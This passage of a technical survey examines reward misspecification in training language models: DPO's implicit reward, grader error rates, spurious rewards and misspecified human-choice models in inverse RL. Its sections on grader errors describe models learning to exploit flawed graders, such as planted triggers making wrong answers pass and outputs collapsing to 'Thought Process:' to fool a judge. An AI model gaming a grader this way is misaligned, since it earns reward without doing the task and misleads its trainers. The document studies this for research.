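DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, avoids some of these problems by never fitting a reward function explicitly. But it fits one implicitly. If π₀ is the original policy, π the trained one and λ the weight of the KL penalty, DPO treats

r(a) = λ log(π(a) / π₀(a))

as the reward of answer *a* and fits it to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. If the policy could be any probability distribution, it could express every reward function up to a constant, and DPO would give the same result as fitting a reward model and then optimising it. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers to possible prompts. Most reward functions therefore have no matching policy.

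Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what DPO does in that case. It picks the policy that minimises

Σ n(a, b) · D(a, b),

where *n*(*a*, *b*) is the number of comparisons between answers *a* and *b*, and *D*(*a*, *b*) is the KL divergence between the raters' real preferences for that pair and those implied by the policy. This is the best fit of a wrong model, and it depends on which pairs someone chose to compare, much as the best fit in a Berk–Nash equilibrium depends on which actions the learner takes.

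In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one parameter, θ. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can make answer 1 more likely only by making answer 2 less likely. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1. The table gives the result for λ = 10 and unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

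| Training method and comparisons | θ | Probability of the best answer | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, nearly all between answers 1 and 3 | +0.10 | 30% | 0.97 |
| DPO, equal numbers for each pair | −0.04 | 35% | 1.01 |
| DPO, nearly all between answers 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 35% | 1.02 |
| DPO, nearly all between answers 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 40% | 1.07 |
| Correct reward model, then optimisation | −0.05 | 35% | 1.02 |

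In the top row, raters correctly prefer answer 1 to answer 3, and DPO raises θ to fit this preference. This lowers the probability of the best answer, which the raters hardly ever saw, and leaves the policy worse than before training. Optimising a correct reward model with the same limited policy can't reduce the average reward, because the policy can always be left unchanged. The policy in the fourth row earns more reward than the one in the last row, but it also moves further from the original policy, and the extra reward doesn't make up for the larger KL penalty.

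The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ(*a*) to the implicit reward of each answer. This lets the loss fit preferences that the policy cannot express. To stop the extra numbers from absorbing what the policy should learn, AuxDPO allows only adjustments that, as rewards, would give the policy no reason to change when it starts from π₀. In the example this means that δ must be the same for answers 1 and 2. The true rewards then have an exact representation:

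(1, 2, 0) = −0.5 · (1, −1, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

Since λθ is −0.5, θ is −0.05, as in the last row of the table. This is the only solution, however unevenly the comparisons are spread, as long as they connect all three answers. If raters compared only answers 1 and 3, many combinations of θ and δ would fit equally well. For other policies, the proof of the repair relies on an approximation that is accurate only when λ is large and the policy stays close to where it started.

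Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, on UltraFeedback, a general collection of comparisons, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects they list, including biology, history and law, while AuxDPO lowered it in none. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO, a smaller difference. They report that AuxDPO outperformed the other methods on all three models, but IPO, a rival method, improved accuracy more in one of their tests on Llama 3.2 1B.

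It is less certain that the gains support the theory. The theory's argument relies on having far more possible answers than parameters, which leaves room for many adjustments that don't affect the policy. But a training set contains far fewer answers than a large model has parameters. If the gradients of those answers' log-probabilities are linearly independent, the only adjustment that meets the condition exactly is zero, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. The practical version replaces the condition with a penalty, so it can still make nonzero adjustments, but in that case they are not the harmless ones in the proof. The tests also did not include reinforcement learning with a separately trained reward model, the method whose result AuxDPO is meant to reproduce.

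## Errors in graders and other reward channels

A learner that could represent the true reward exactly can still go wrong if the rewards it observes contain errors. The simplest error-prone reward channel is a grader that marks each answer pass or fail, such as a program that compares answers with a key or runs unit tests on code. Let ρ₀ be the share of wrong answers that the grader passes (false positives) and ρ₁ the share of right answers that it fails (false negatives).

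### Constant error rates

Let the true reward *r* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Right answers pass with probability 1 − ρ₁ and wrong ones with probability ρ₀, so the expected observed reward is

r(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − r)ρ₀ = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · r.

Replacing *r* with a policy's accuracy in the same formula gives the policy's pass rate. Since ρ₀ is the same for every policy, the grader's errors affect comparisons only through the multiplier 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, which researchers often call J. The grader from an earlier section, which passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, has a J of 0.6. A policy that is right 60% of the time passes 66% of the time, and one that is right 50% of the time passes 60% of the time. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so the learner needs about 2.6 times as many graded answers to tell the policies apart with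 the same confidence. If the two error rates add up to 1, the marks carry no information. If they add up to more than 1, the ranking reverses. With a grader that passes 70% of wrong answers and fails 50% of right ones, the better policy passes 58% of the time and the worse one 60%.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies this formula to the training of language models. It concludes that grader errors mostly just slow training while J is positive, and that more computing power does not help once J is zero or negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports evidence for and against this conclusion. Lv and colleagues reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 76% under correct marks. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of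 similar size from Meta, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was then 0.4.

False positives also tend to do more harm than false negatives at the same J. One reason may be the way GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the usual algorithm for this kind of training, scales marks. GRPO samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the marks' standard deviation. The subtraction removes ρ₀, but the standard deviation still depends on it. Suppose only 10% of answers are right and J is 0.3. If the grader passes 60% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, the average marks of right and wrong answers differ by 0.62 standard deviations. If it instead passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 60% of right ones, they differ by 0.89. For a model that is usually right, false negatives would reduce the difference more.

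### Errors that depend on the answer

The ranking survives constant error rates because every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that a chatbot can answer in two styles. Plain answers are right 60% of the time, and the grader marks them perfectly. Elaborate answers are right 50% of the time, but the grader passes 30% of the wrong ones. Their pass rate is

0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.65,

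so the grader favours the less accurate style. It would do so whenever it passed more than 20% of wrong elaborate answers.

If 5% of the chatbot's answers are elaborate before training, an auditor will find that the grader passes only about 2% of all wrong answers. Training then makes elaborate answers more common because they receive more reward. Once all the chatbot's answers are elaborate, the grader passes 30% of wrong answers. The overall pass rate has risen from 60% to 65%, while accuracy has fallen from 59.5% to 50%. The audit was correct at the time, but training has since changed the mix of answers. As with the self-confirming beliefs in an earlier section, the learner has no reason to stop based on its own records.

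As in the earlier policy-gradient example, the size of the update depends on each style's share as well as its reward, so a rare style spreads slowly at first. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found a similar dependence by planting errors in the graders of simple arithmetic tasks. The damage depended mainly on how often the model already produced whatever triggered the error, and on how well that behaviour agreed with the true reward. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% after training with a correct grader. It fell to 0.6% when the word "python" made wrong answers pass, and stopped at 64.3% when the trigger was opening with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread, because it gave too little extra reward.

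A grader that makes fewer errors at the start can even lead to a worse result. In another experiment, the grader accepted any number within a certain distance of the right answer. The experimenters then halved this range by accepting only numbers on one side of the right answer. The new grader passed fewer wrong answers at first, but the trained models did worse, apparently because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Both graders eventually passed nearly all wrong answers.

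Some grading errors depend on the answer but give the model nothing general to learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) identified programming tasks whose unit tests pass wrong code and compared them with what happened in training. Gupta and Joshi report that these leaky tests added about 8 points to the training reward while accuracy on other problems barely changed, and that false positives did not grow over 800 training steps. A wrong program that passes one task's tests does not help with the next task, so there is no general trick for training to reinforce. False negatives can change behaviour too. One model switched to Chinese when a grader rejected correct answers in English.

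### The highest of many noisy scores

Noise can mislead a learner even if it averages to zero for every answer. Suppose a chatbot writes ten answers of equal quality, and a scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is on average 1.54 above the true quality, and with 100 answers it is 2.51 above. The highest score is biased upward because it probably belongs to an answer with a large positive error.

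This overestimate need not lead to a bad choice. If the answers also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 scores is about 3.5 above average. Half of that is quality and half is scoring error, so the chosen answer is still much better than a typical one. But when some answers have noisier scores than others, trying more answers can make the choice worse. Suppose the chatbot writes ordinary answers with a quality of 1, which the scorer judges exactly, and strange ones with a quality of 0, which it scores with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. With one of each, the strange answer wins 16% of the time. With ten of each, a strange answer wins 82% of the time, and with 100 of each it is practically certain to win.

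Averaging several scores for each answer solves this problem if the scorer's errors are independent each time. With 25 scores per answer, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.2, and even the highest average score among 100 strange answers will almost never reach 1. Averaging does not help with a trained reward model, which normally gives the same answer the same score every time.

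A pass/fail grader's errors also limit how much a model can gain by retrying until an answer passes. In the earlier example of a model that is right 20% of the time, 42 out of 100 answers passed, but only 18 of those were right. The first answer to pass is therefore right 43% of the time, however many attempts the model makes.

### How often real graders err

The table gives error rates from the studies that Gupta and Joshi review. MBPP is a collection of short programming tasks.

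| Grader | Material | Reported errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based answer checkers | Mathematics | fail 7–14% of right answers |
| Rule-based answer checkers | General science | fail 42–65% of right answers |
| A rule-based checker | MATH-500 | fails 10.4% of right answers, passes no wrong ones |
| A language model as judge | MATH-500 | fails 16.2% of right answers, passes 33.6% of wrong ones |
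| Original unit tests | MBPP | pass 15.3% of programs that stricter tests reject |
| Llama-3-70B as judge | Single symbols and stock opening phrases | passes 80.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Single symbols and stock opening phrases | passes 14.6% |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. How often they do this depends heavily on their settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. Language models used as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, J is 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. The unit-test figure probably overstates the problem, since inspection showed that only about half of the programs it counts were really wrong.

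An audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected found that 38.5% were right. This is a share of the rejected answers, whereas the false-negative rate, ρ₁, is a share of the right answers. If the checker had passed 60 out of every 100 answers, all of them right, about 15 of the 40 it rejected would also have been right, and the false-negative rate would be 15 out of 75, or 20%.

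Nearly all these measurements come from fixed sets of answers, and the errors can change as the model being graded improves. One judge that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a strong one. Training can also expose errors that an audit would miss. When researchers trained a model against a judge that was easily fooled by opening phrases, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

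Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. The experiments with planted triggers support this well, but only in a narrow range of settings. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Correcting for known error rates

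Wang, Liu and Li proposed an early correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018; conference version 2020). It uses a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each observed reward given each true reward. Every observed reward is replaced with a surrogate, chosen so that the average surrogate equals the true reward. For a pass/fail grader, a pass counts as (1 − ρ₀)/J and a fail as −ρ₀/J, where ρ₀ is the probability that a wrong answer passes and J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If 30% of wrong answers pass and 10% of right answers fail, these values are 1.17 and −0.5. A right answer then receives 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and a wrong one 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. The correction also magnifies the noise, because the gap between a pass and a fail becomes 1/J, which is 1.67 here but would be 10 if J were 0.1.

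To estimate the matrix, Wang, Liu and Li collect repeated rewards for the same state and action, infer the true reward from them and count how often the observations differ from it. This works only if the true reward is fixed for that state and action, because accurate reports of a varying reward look the same as noisy reports of a fixed one. Like double grading, the method fails if the grader repeats its mistakes exactly. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the matrix to continuous rewards by dividing them into intervals, and it includes errors that change which policy looks best. Such errors can easily occur with three or more reward levels. If the channel reports a true reward of 2 as 1 in 50% of cases and a true reward of 1 as 2 in 80%, the average reported rewards are 1.5 and 1.8, so the lower reward looks higher.

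Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted the idea to language models. Their backward correction uses the surrogate above, which they write as (observed reward − ρ₀)/J. It needs both error rates. Their forward correction needs only ρ₁ and works as follows:

1. The language model writes several answers to each question, and the grader marks them.
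2. The algorithm gives each passed answer a weight of ρ₁ and each failed answer a weight of ρ₁ − 1.
3. It changes the log-probability of each answer in proportion to this weight, with GRPO's usual limits on the size of the change.

If the grader passes 10% of wrong answers (ρ₀) and fails 20% of right ones (ρ₁), the weights are 0.2 for a pass and −0.8 for a fail. Right answers pass 80% of the time, so their average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers pass 10% of the time, so their average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the update therefore only lowers the probability of wrong answers. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to one, this raises the probability of right answers, and the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect grader.

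#### Experiments with planted and real errors

Cai and colleagues trained four models on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, with eight answers per question, and tested them on six other sets. They first added random errors to the marks at rates of 10% and 20%. Both corrections outperformed uncorrected training and came close to training with correct marks. Uncorrected training also damaged other abilities. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% without correction but stayed at about 74% with either correction.

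The backward correction did worse when the assumed rates were too high, since this makes the assumed J too small. The forward correction hardly changed when its estimate of ρ₁ was off by up to 10 points.

With a real rule-based checker, they estimated ρ₁, the share of correct answers that the checker fails, by rechecking a sample of failed answers during training. The program sends each failed answer with a probability of 10% to TinyV, a small language model trained as a judge, and multiplies the number of reversed verdicts by ten. For example, if the checker passes 424 of 1,024 answers and TinyV reverses 14 of the 60 failures it receives, the estimate is 140 wrongly failed answers, and ρ₁ is 140/(140 + 424), or about 25%. The program averages this with earlier estimates to reduce chance variation. The method assumes that the checker passes no wrong answers and that TinyV's verdicts are correct.

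The table gives average accuracy on the six test sets, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Trained on checker's marks | Trained on judge's marks | Appeals only | Appeals and forward correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
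| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the result of training on the checker's marks. When the test allowed eight attempts per problem, the correction gave no advantage to the smaller Qwen model or to Llama. Training on the judge's marks was always worse than training on the checker's, as expected from the values of J for the judge and the checker.

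#### What the corrections can change

The reason these corrections help is not obvious. With constant error rates, the expected uncorrected update already points in the right direction and is J times as large as it would be without errors. Both corrections only rescale the marks or add a constant, so they cannot change which policy has the highest expected reward. Cai and colleagues leave out GRPO's usual standardisation because, as they acknowledge in an appendix, it would cancel either correction almost exactly. The gains must come from how the corrections affect the size of the updates, the limits on them and the balance with the KL penalty. The experiment with planted errors has no condition that changes the scaling without applying a correction, so we cannot tell from it how much the error model itself contributes.

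A further test by Cai and colleagues strengthens this doubt. They made the grader's errors depend on the answer's format. The grader passed 20% of wrong answers in every format, and failed 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, so a right answer was always more likely to pass than a wrong one. Yet uncorrected training reduced the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to about 31% and 32%. The formula above does not predict this loss, so the training set-up probably caused some of it.

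Neither correction would help with the elaborate answers described earlier, because applying the same formula to both styles leaves 65% above 60%. A correction with a separate rate for each style would work, since (0.65 − 0.30)/0.70 is 0.50, but someone would first have to discover that the error rate depends on style. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against errors that a model can learn to exploit. They also report that the forward correction failed in one case even with the true error rates, where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes and the errors therefore depended on the question.

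### Training on random and wrong rewards

If a coin toss decides every mark, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are both 50%, J is zero and the model should learn nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly anyway. They trained it with five kinds of reward and measured the change in its accuracy on MATH-500, which started at 49.4%.

| Answers that receive a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
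| --- | --- |
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong answer that had been the most common | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers that put something in the required box | 13.8 |

The results depended strongly on the model:

- **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** also improved with every reward, but with random rewards only after about 100 steps.
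- **Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B**, the general-purpose versions, clearly improved with all the non-random rewards, including the one for wrong answers.
- **OLMo2-7B**, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct rewards, both before and after fine-tuning on example answers.
- **Llama models** with 3 and 8 billion parameters gained little from random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse.

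The gains also depended on the test set. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data, the effects of all rewards except the correct one ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

#### Code and clipping

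Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with random rewards. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. This shift towards code can explain at most 11.5 points of the 21.4-point gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, and using it in all of them would have raised it to 60.9%.

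In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the rule by which GRPO limits how far an update can move a probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, explain how this could favour what a model already tends to do. With a typical limit of 20%, a token (a word or part of a word) that starts with a probability of 50% has a permitted range of 40% to 60%. If its probability falls below that range, bad marks no longer lower it but good marks still raise it, and above the range the reverse is true. Random marks therefore tend to push the probability back into the range. For a token that starts at 85%, the range runs from 68% to 102%. Its probability can't exceed 100%, so it never goes above the range, and the only systematic push is upwards. Over many updates, this makes likely tokens even more likely.

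The size of this effect is disputed. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under random rewards makes outputs more predictable, but that greater predictability alone is not enough to improve accuracy. They argue that spurious rewards can also help when the model has not seen the test problems before. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), such rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although it almost never wrote code before or after training, so this training can bring out behaviours other than code reasoning.

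#### Test problems in the training data

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had been trained on the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that many MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

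Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on them. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards to small and unstable changes, and reversed rewards to a rapid collapse. They conclude that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis and looks for the mechanism inside the model.

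The arithmetic experiment does not settle whether memorisation is the explanation, because its problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Their answers are long decimals, and the correct reward gives partial credit for close answers. Wu and colleagues' account of clipping requires only that the right tokens start with a high probability, which can happen because the model has memorised the answer or because it is using a familiar method that usually works.

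#### How much the models improved

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. They concluded that most of the papers had substantially under-reported these scores, and that in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the properly tested original. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is sensitive to small details of the test. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that about 20% of the model's answers to MATH-500 end in repetition, which can prevent it from stating a final result. Putting one solved example in the prompt raised its score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, a larger increase than random rewards achieved.

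*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) deliberately uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. Two versions of a model changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. In another experiment, where the questions were random tokens, final accuracy varied widely depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. So the outcome depends on the model's starting state and on the prompts, neither of which appears in the formula for J.

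These explanations are compatible. A model may have already learned many of the test answers, fail to state them in the required format, and then learn the format because clipping reinforces its most likely behaviour. The experiments do not show how much each factor contributes, but they show that a gain on an old test set is poor evidence that a reward signal was informative.

### Rewards that could be wrong anywhere

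The corrections above assume that the designer knows something about the errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues asked what a learner can do without such knowledge. In their version of a Markov decision process, a corruption function that can vary by state maps each state's true reward to the reward the learner observes. Their example is a robot that receives a high reward when it stands in the shower, perhaps only because the water affects its reward sensor.

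The "no free lunch" theorem in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" implies that if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, no learner can do well in all cases. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let a state's true reward be *r* in one world and 1 − *r* in another. Corruption can make the observed rewards identical in both worlds, so the learner behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total of *G* over *T* steps in the first world, it collects *T* − *G* in the second. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the first world. The learner's regret is then *M* − *G* in the first world and *G* − *m* in the second. These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is half of *M* − *m* or more. The worst possible policy has a regret of *M* − *m*, so no learner can cut the worst-case regret by more than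 half.

If the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 for baking cakes, and these observations are true, showering is better by 0.4. In the opposite world, the robot observes the same rewards, but the true rewards are 0 for showering and 0.4 for baking, so baking is better by 0.4. A robot that always showers or always bakes loses 0.4 per period in one of the two worlds, and one that divides its time equally loses 0.2 per period in both. More observations of the same kind would not help, just as more marks did not help detect the grader whose errors left the fit perfect.

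The theorem still allows a learner to succeed if it can rule out some worlds. Assuming that a grader's error rates are constant and add up to less than 1 excludes the opposite world, in which every right answer fails and every wrong one passes. A learner can also use evidence about a state's reward that comes from outside that state. Readings taken in the shower may all be wrong for the same reason, but the robot could also ask a person in the kitchen or consult a record of earlier showers. If at most *q* sources are corrupt and the others report the true reward, 2*q* + 1 sources are enough, because most of them are then accurate. For example, the robot needs three sources if one is corrupt.

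If several sources share an error, each one counts toward the number of corrupt sources. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes, which are too few to outvote even one corrupt source.

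## Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A robot whose own readings are unreliable can turn to a person, but it then has to interpret what the person does. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. The inferred reward has to match what the person wants if a system will use it to act for them in new situations, but not if the aim is only to imitate them.

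The inference depends on a choice rule, an assumption about how someone with a given reward would behave. In the cases below, only this rule is wrong. The people know the relevant facts, unless stated otherwise, and the learner knows which options they had.

### Three choice rules

Skalse and Abate (2023) write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms assume people choose by one of three rules. In the first two, the value of an action is the expected total discounted reward if the person takes it and acts optimally afterwards.

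- Under the optimality rule, the person always takes an action with the highest value.
- Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · value).
- Under the maximum causal entropy rule, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, now and later. A weight α sets the size of the bonus.

The last two rules give the same probabilities for a single choice but can give different ones when one choice leads to others. Suppose a person can take an item worth 1 and stop, or enter a second room and take one of four items worth 0.5 each. With β = 1, a Boltzmann chooser takes the first item 62% of the time. With α = 1, an entropy maximiser values the second room at 0.5 + log 4 = 1.89, because a random pick among four items earns a bonus, and enters it 71% of the time. A learner that expected Boltzmann behaviour would conclude that the items in the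 room were better than the first one.

### Consistency that varies between comparisons

The Boltzmann rule can also fail if people choose more consistently in some cases than in others. Suppose raters find answers A and B easy to compare, but judge B against C erratically because both are long proofs. The learner assumes β = 1 for every comparison.

| Comparison | True difference | Real β | Better answer wins | Inferred difference |
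| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C against B | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| A against B | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 1 |

C is truly better than A by 0.5, but the learner ranks A above C by 0.5. The learner can estimate only the product of β and the difference in reward from the data. The ranking reverses because the raters are four times as consistent when comparing A with B as when comparing C with B, while the difference between C and B is only twice the difference between A and B. The learner's model fits both percentages exactly, so more ratings of the same two pairs would only make it more certain of the wrong ranking.

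An error in β that is the same for every comparison does much less damage. If the real β were 0.5 for both pairs, the learner would infer differences of 0.5 and 0.25, which are half the true values but in the right order. The scale still matters if someone weighs the reward against something else. For example, halving every difference has the same effect on a chatbot's training as doubling the KL penalty.

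Comparing A with C directly would help. If the raters judged that pair with β = 1, they would prefer C 62% of the time. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, C's best-fitting score would be about 0.2 higher than A's. The fitted scores would predict that A beats B 66% of the time instead of the actual 73%, which would reveal the misfit. A designer could instead give each kind of comparison its own β, but would then need some pairs of each kind whose true difference was already known.

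### What each rule tolerates

For each rule a learner might assume, Skalse and Abate work out exactly which mistakes still let it infer a reward equivalent to the true one. Let *f* be the assumed rule and *g* the real one, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function *R* for which *f*(*R*) equals *g*(*R**), where *R** is the true reward. They call *f* robust to *g* if every such *R* is equivalent to *R**. The definition also requires that *f* and *g* differ, that assuming *f* would give an equivalent reward if *f* were correct, and that *g* never produces a policy that *f* cannot produce.

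They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions meet the stricter standard exactly when one can turn into the other through three kinds of change:

- The first multiplies all rewards by a positive number.
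- The second, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*, where Φ is any function of the state. Along any route these additions cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state.
- The third redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average.

The table gives the real behaviour that each rule tolerates.

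| Assumed rule | Optimal policies still correct | Order of all policies still correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimality | no other behaviour | never, even if the rule is right |
| Boltzmann | any in which the best actions are the most likely | Boltzmann with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | maximum causal entropy with any α |

The Boltzmann row assumes that people take every action with some positive probability. It explains the example with three answers, in which raters chose between A and B in one situation and between C and B in another. They usually chose the better answer in both, so the learner finds the right choice in each situation. But it ranks other policies in the wrong order. It prefers choosing A and then B to choosing B and then C, although the first policy is truly worse. This error matters when the learner must choose between A and C.

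The weaker standard also fails if people usually choose against their own interests. If someone would be better off working but looks at their phone 60% of the time, the learner concludes that the phone is better.

The optimality rule treats every observed action as optimal, so a single slip counts as evidence that the slip was a good choice. Even with a perfect demonstrator, a learner using this rule can't recover the full order of the options. It also can't tell how much better one option is than another, because a perfect demonstrator picks A over B whether the difference in reward is 0.1 or 10. With a Boltzmann chooser, the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites a related finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan that a learner that knows the type of irrationality can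 sometimes infer more from an irrational person than from an optimal one.

If the reward can be any function of states and actions, the Boltzmann rule can fit any behaviour in which every action has positive probability. A learner could therefore never discover from the fit that people don't follow the rule.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

A choice rule also contains assumptions about how much people discount later rewards and how they expect the world to respond to their actions. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three rules guarantees the right optimal policies if either assumption is wrong.

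Suppose a person receives 9 for entering a room and loses 10 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two rewards are worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so they don't affect the person's choices. Neither would a gain of 9,000 followed by a loss of 10,000. At a discount factor of 0.89, however, the first pair is worth 0.1 and the second is worth 100. A learner that watches this person and assumes 0.89 will reach the same conclusion whether the person's rewards include the first pair, the second or neither, although these reward functions are very different at 0.89. The closer the two discount factors are, the larger the pair must be to cause a given error, but some pair is always large enough.

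Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one. They remove the effects of potential shaping and redistribution from each reward function, scale what is left to a length of 1, and define the distance between two reward functions as half the ordinary distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In a large environment, most pairs chosen at random are nearly at right angles, which puts them about 0.71 apart. If the distance is small, a policy optimised for one reward function is guaranteed to lose little reward under the other. If the assumed discount factor is at all wrong, no choice rule that is unaffected by potential shaping can guarantee a distance below 0.5, except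 in environments where actions have no effect. This limit applies to all three standard choice rules.

The result for dynamics is similar. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, with one number changed so that the averages match, a person walks on a slippery grid. A step to the right lands directly right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly right or down-right and 5 for landing up-right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, a step to the right earns 1 on average under both, so the person behaves identically. On a dry floor, where every step lands where the person intends, going right earns more under the first reward function and going left earns more under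 the second. A learner that assumes a dry floor can't tell which reward function is true.

These theorems are about the worst case among all possible reward functions. The error does no harm in the common situation where a learner with the Boltzmann rule plans in the same environment and keeps its wrong discount factor. The learner then recommends the actions that are best by the person's own discount factor, because its inferred reward reproduces the differences in value behind the person's choices. Correcting the discount factor or using the reward in a different environment can cause errors. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard choice rules, even when it is the right one, guarantees the right optimal policies once the environment's dynamics change.

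#### Small changes in behaviour

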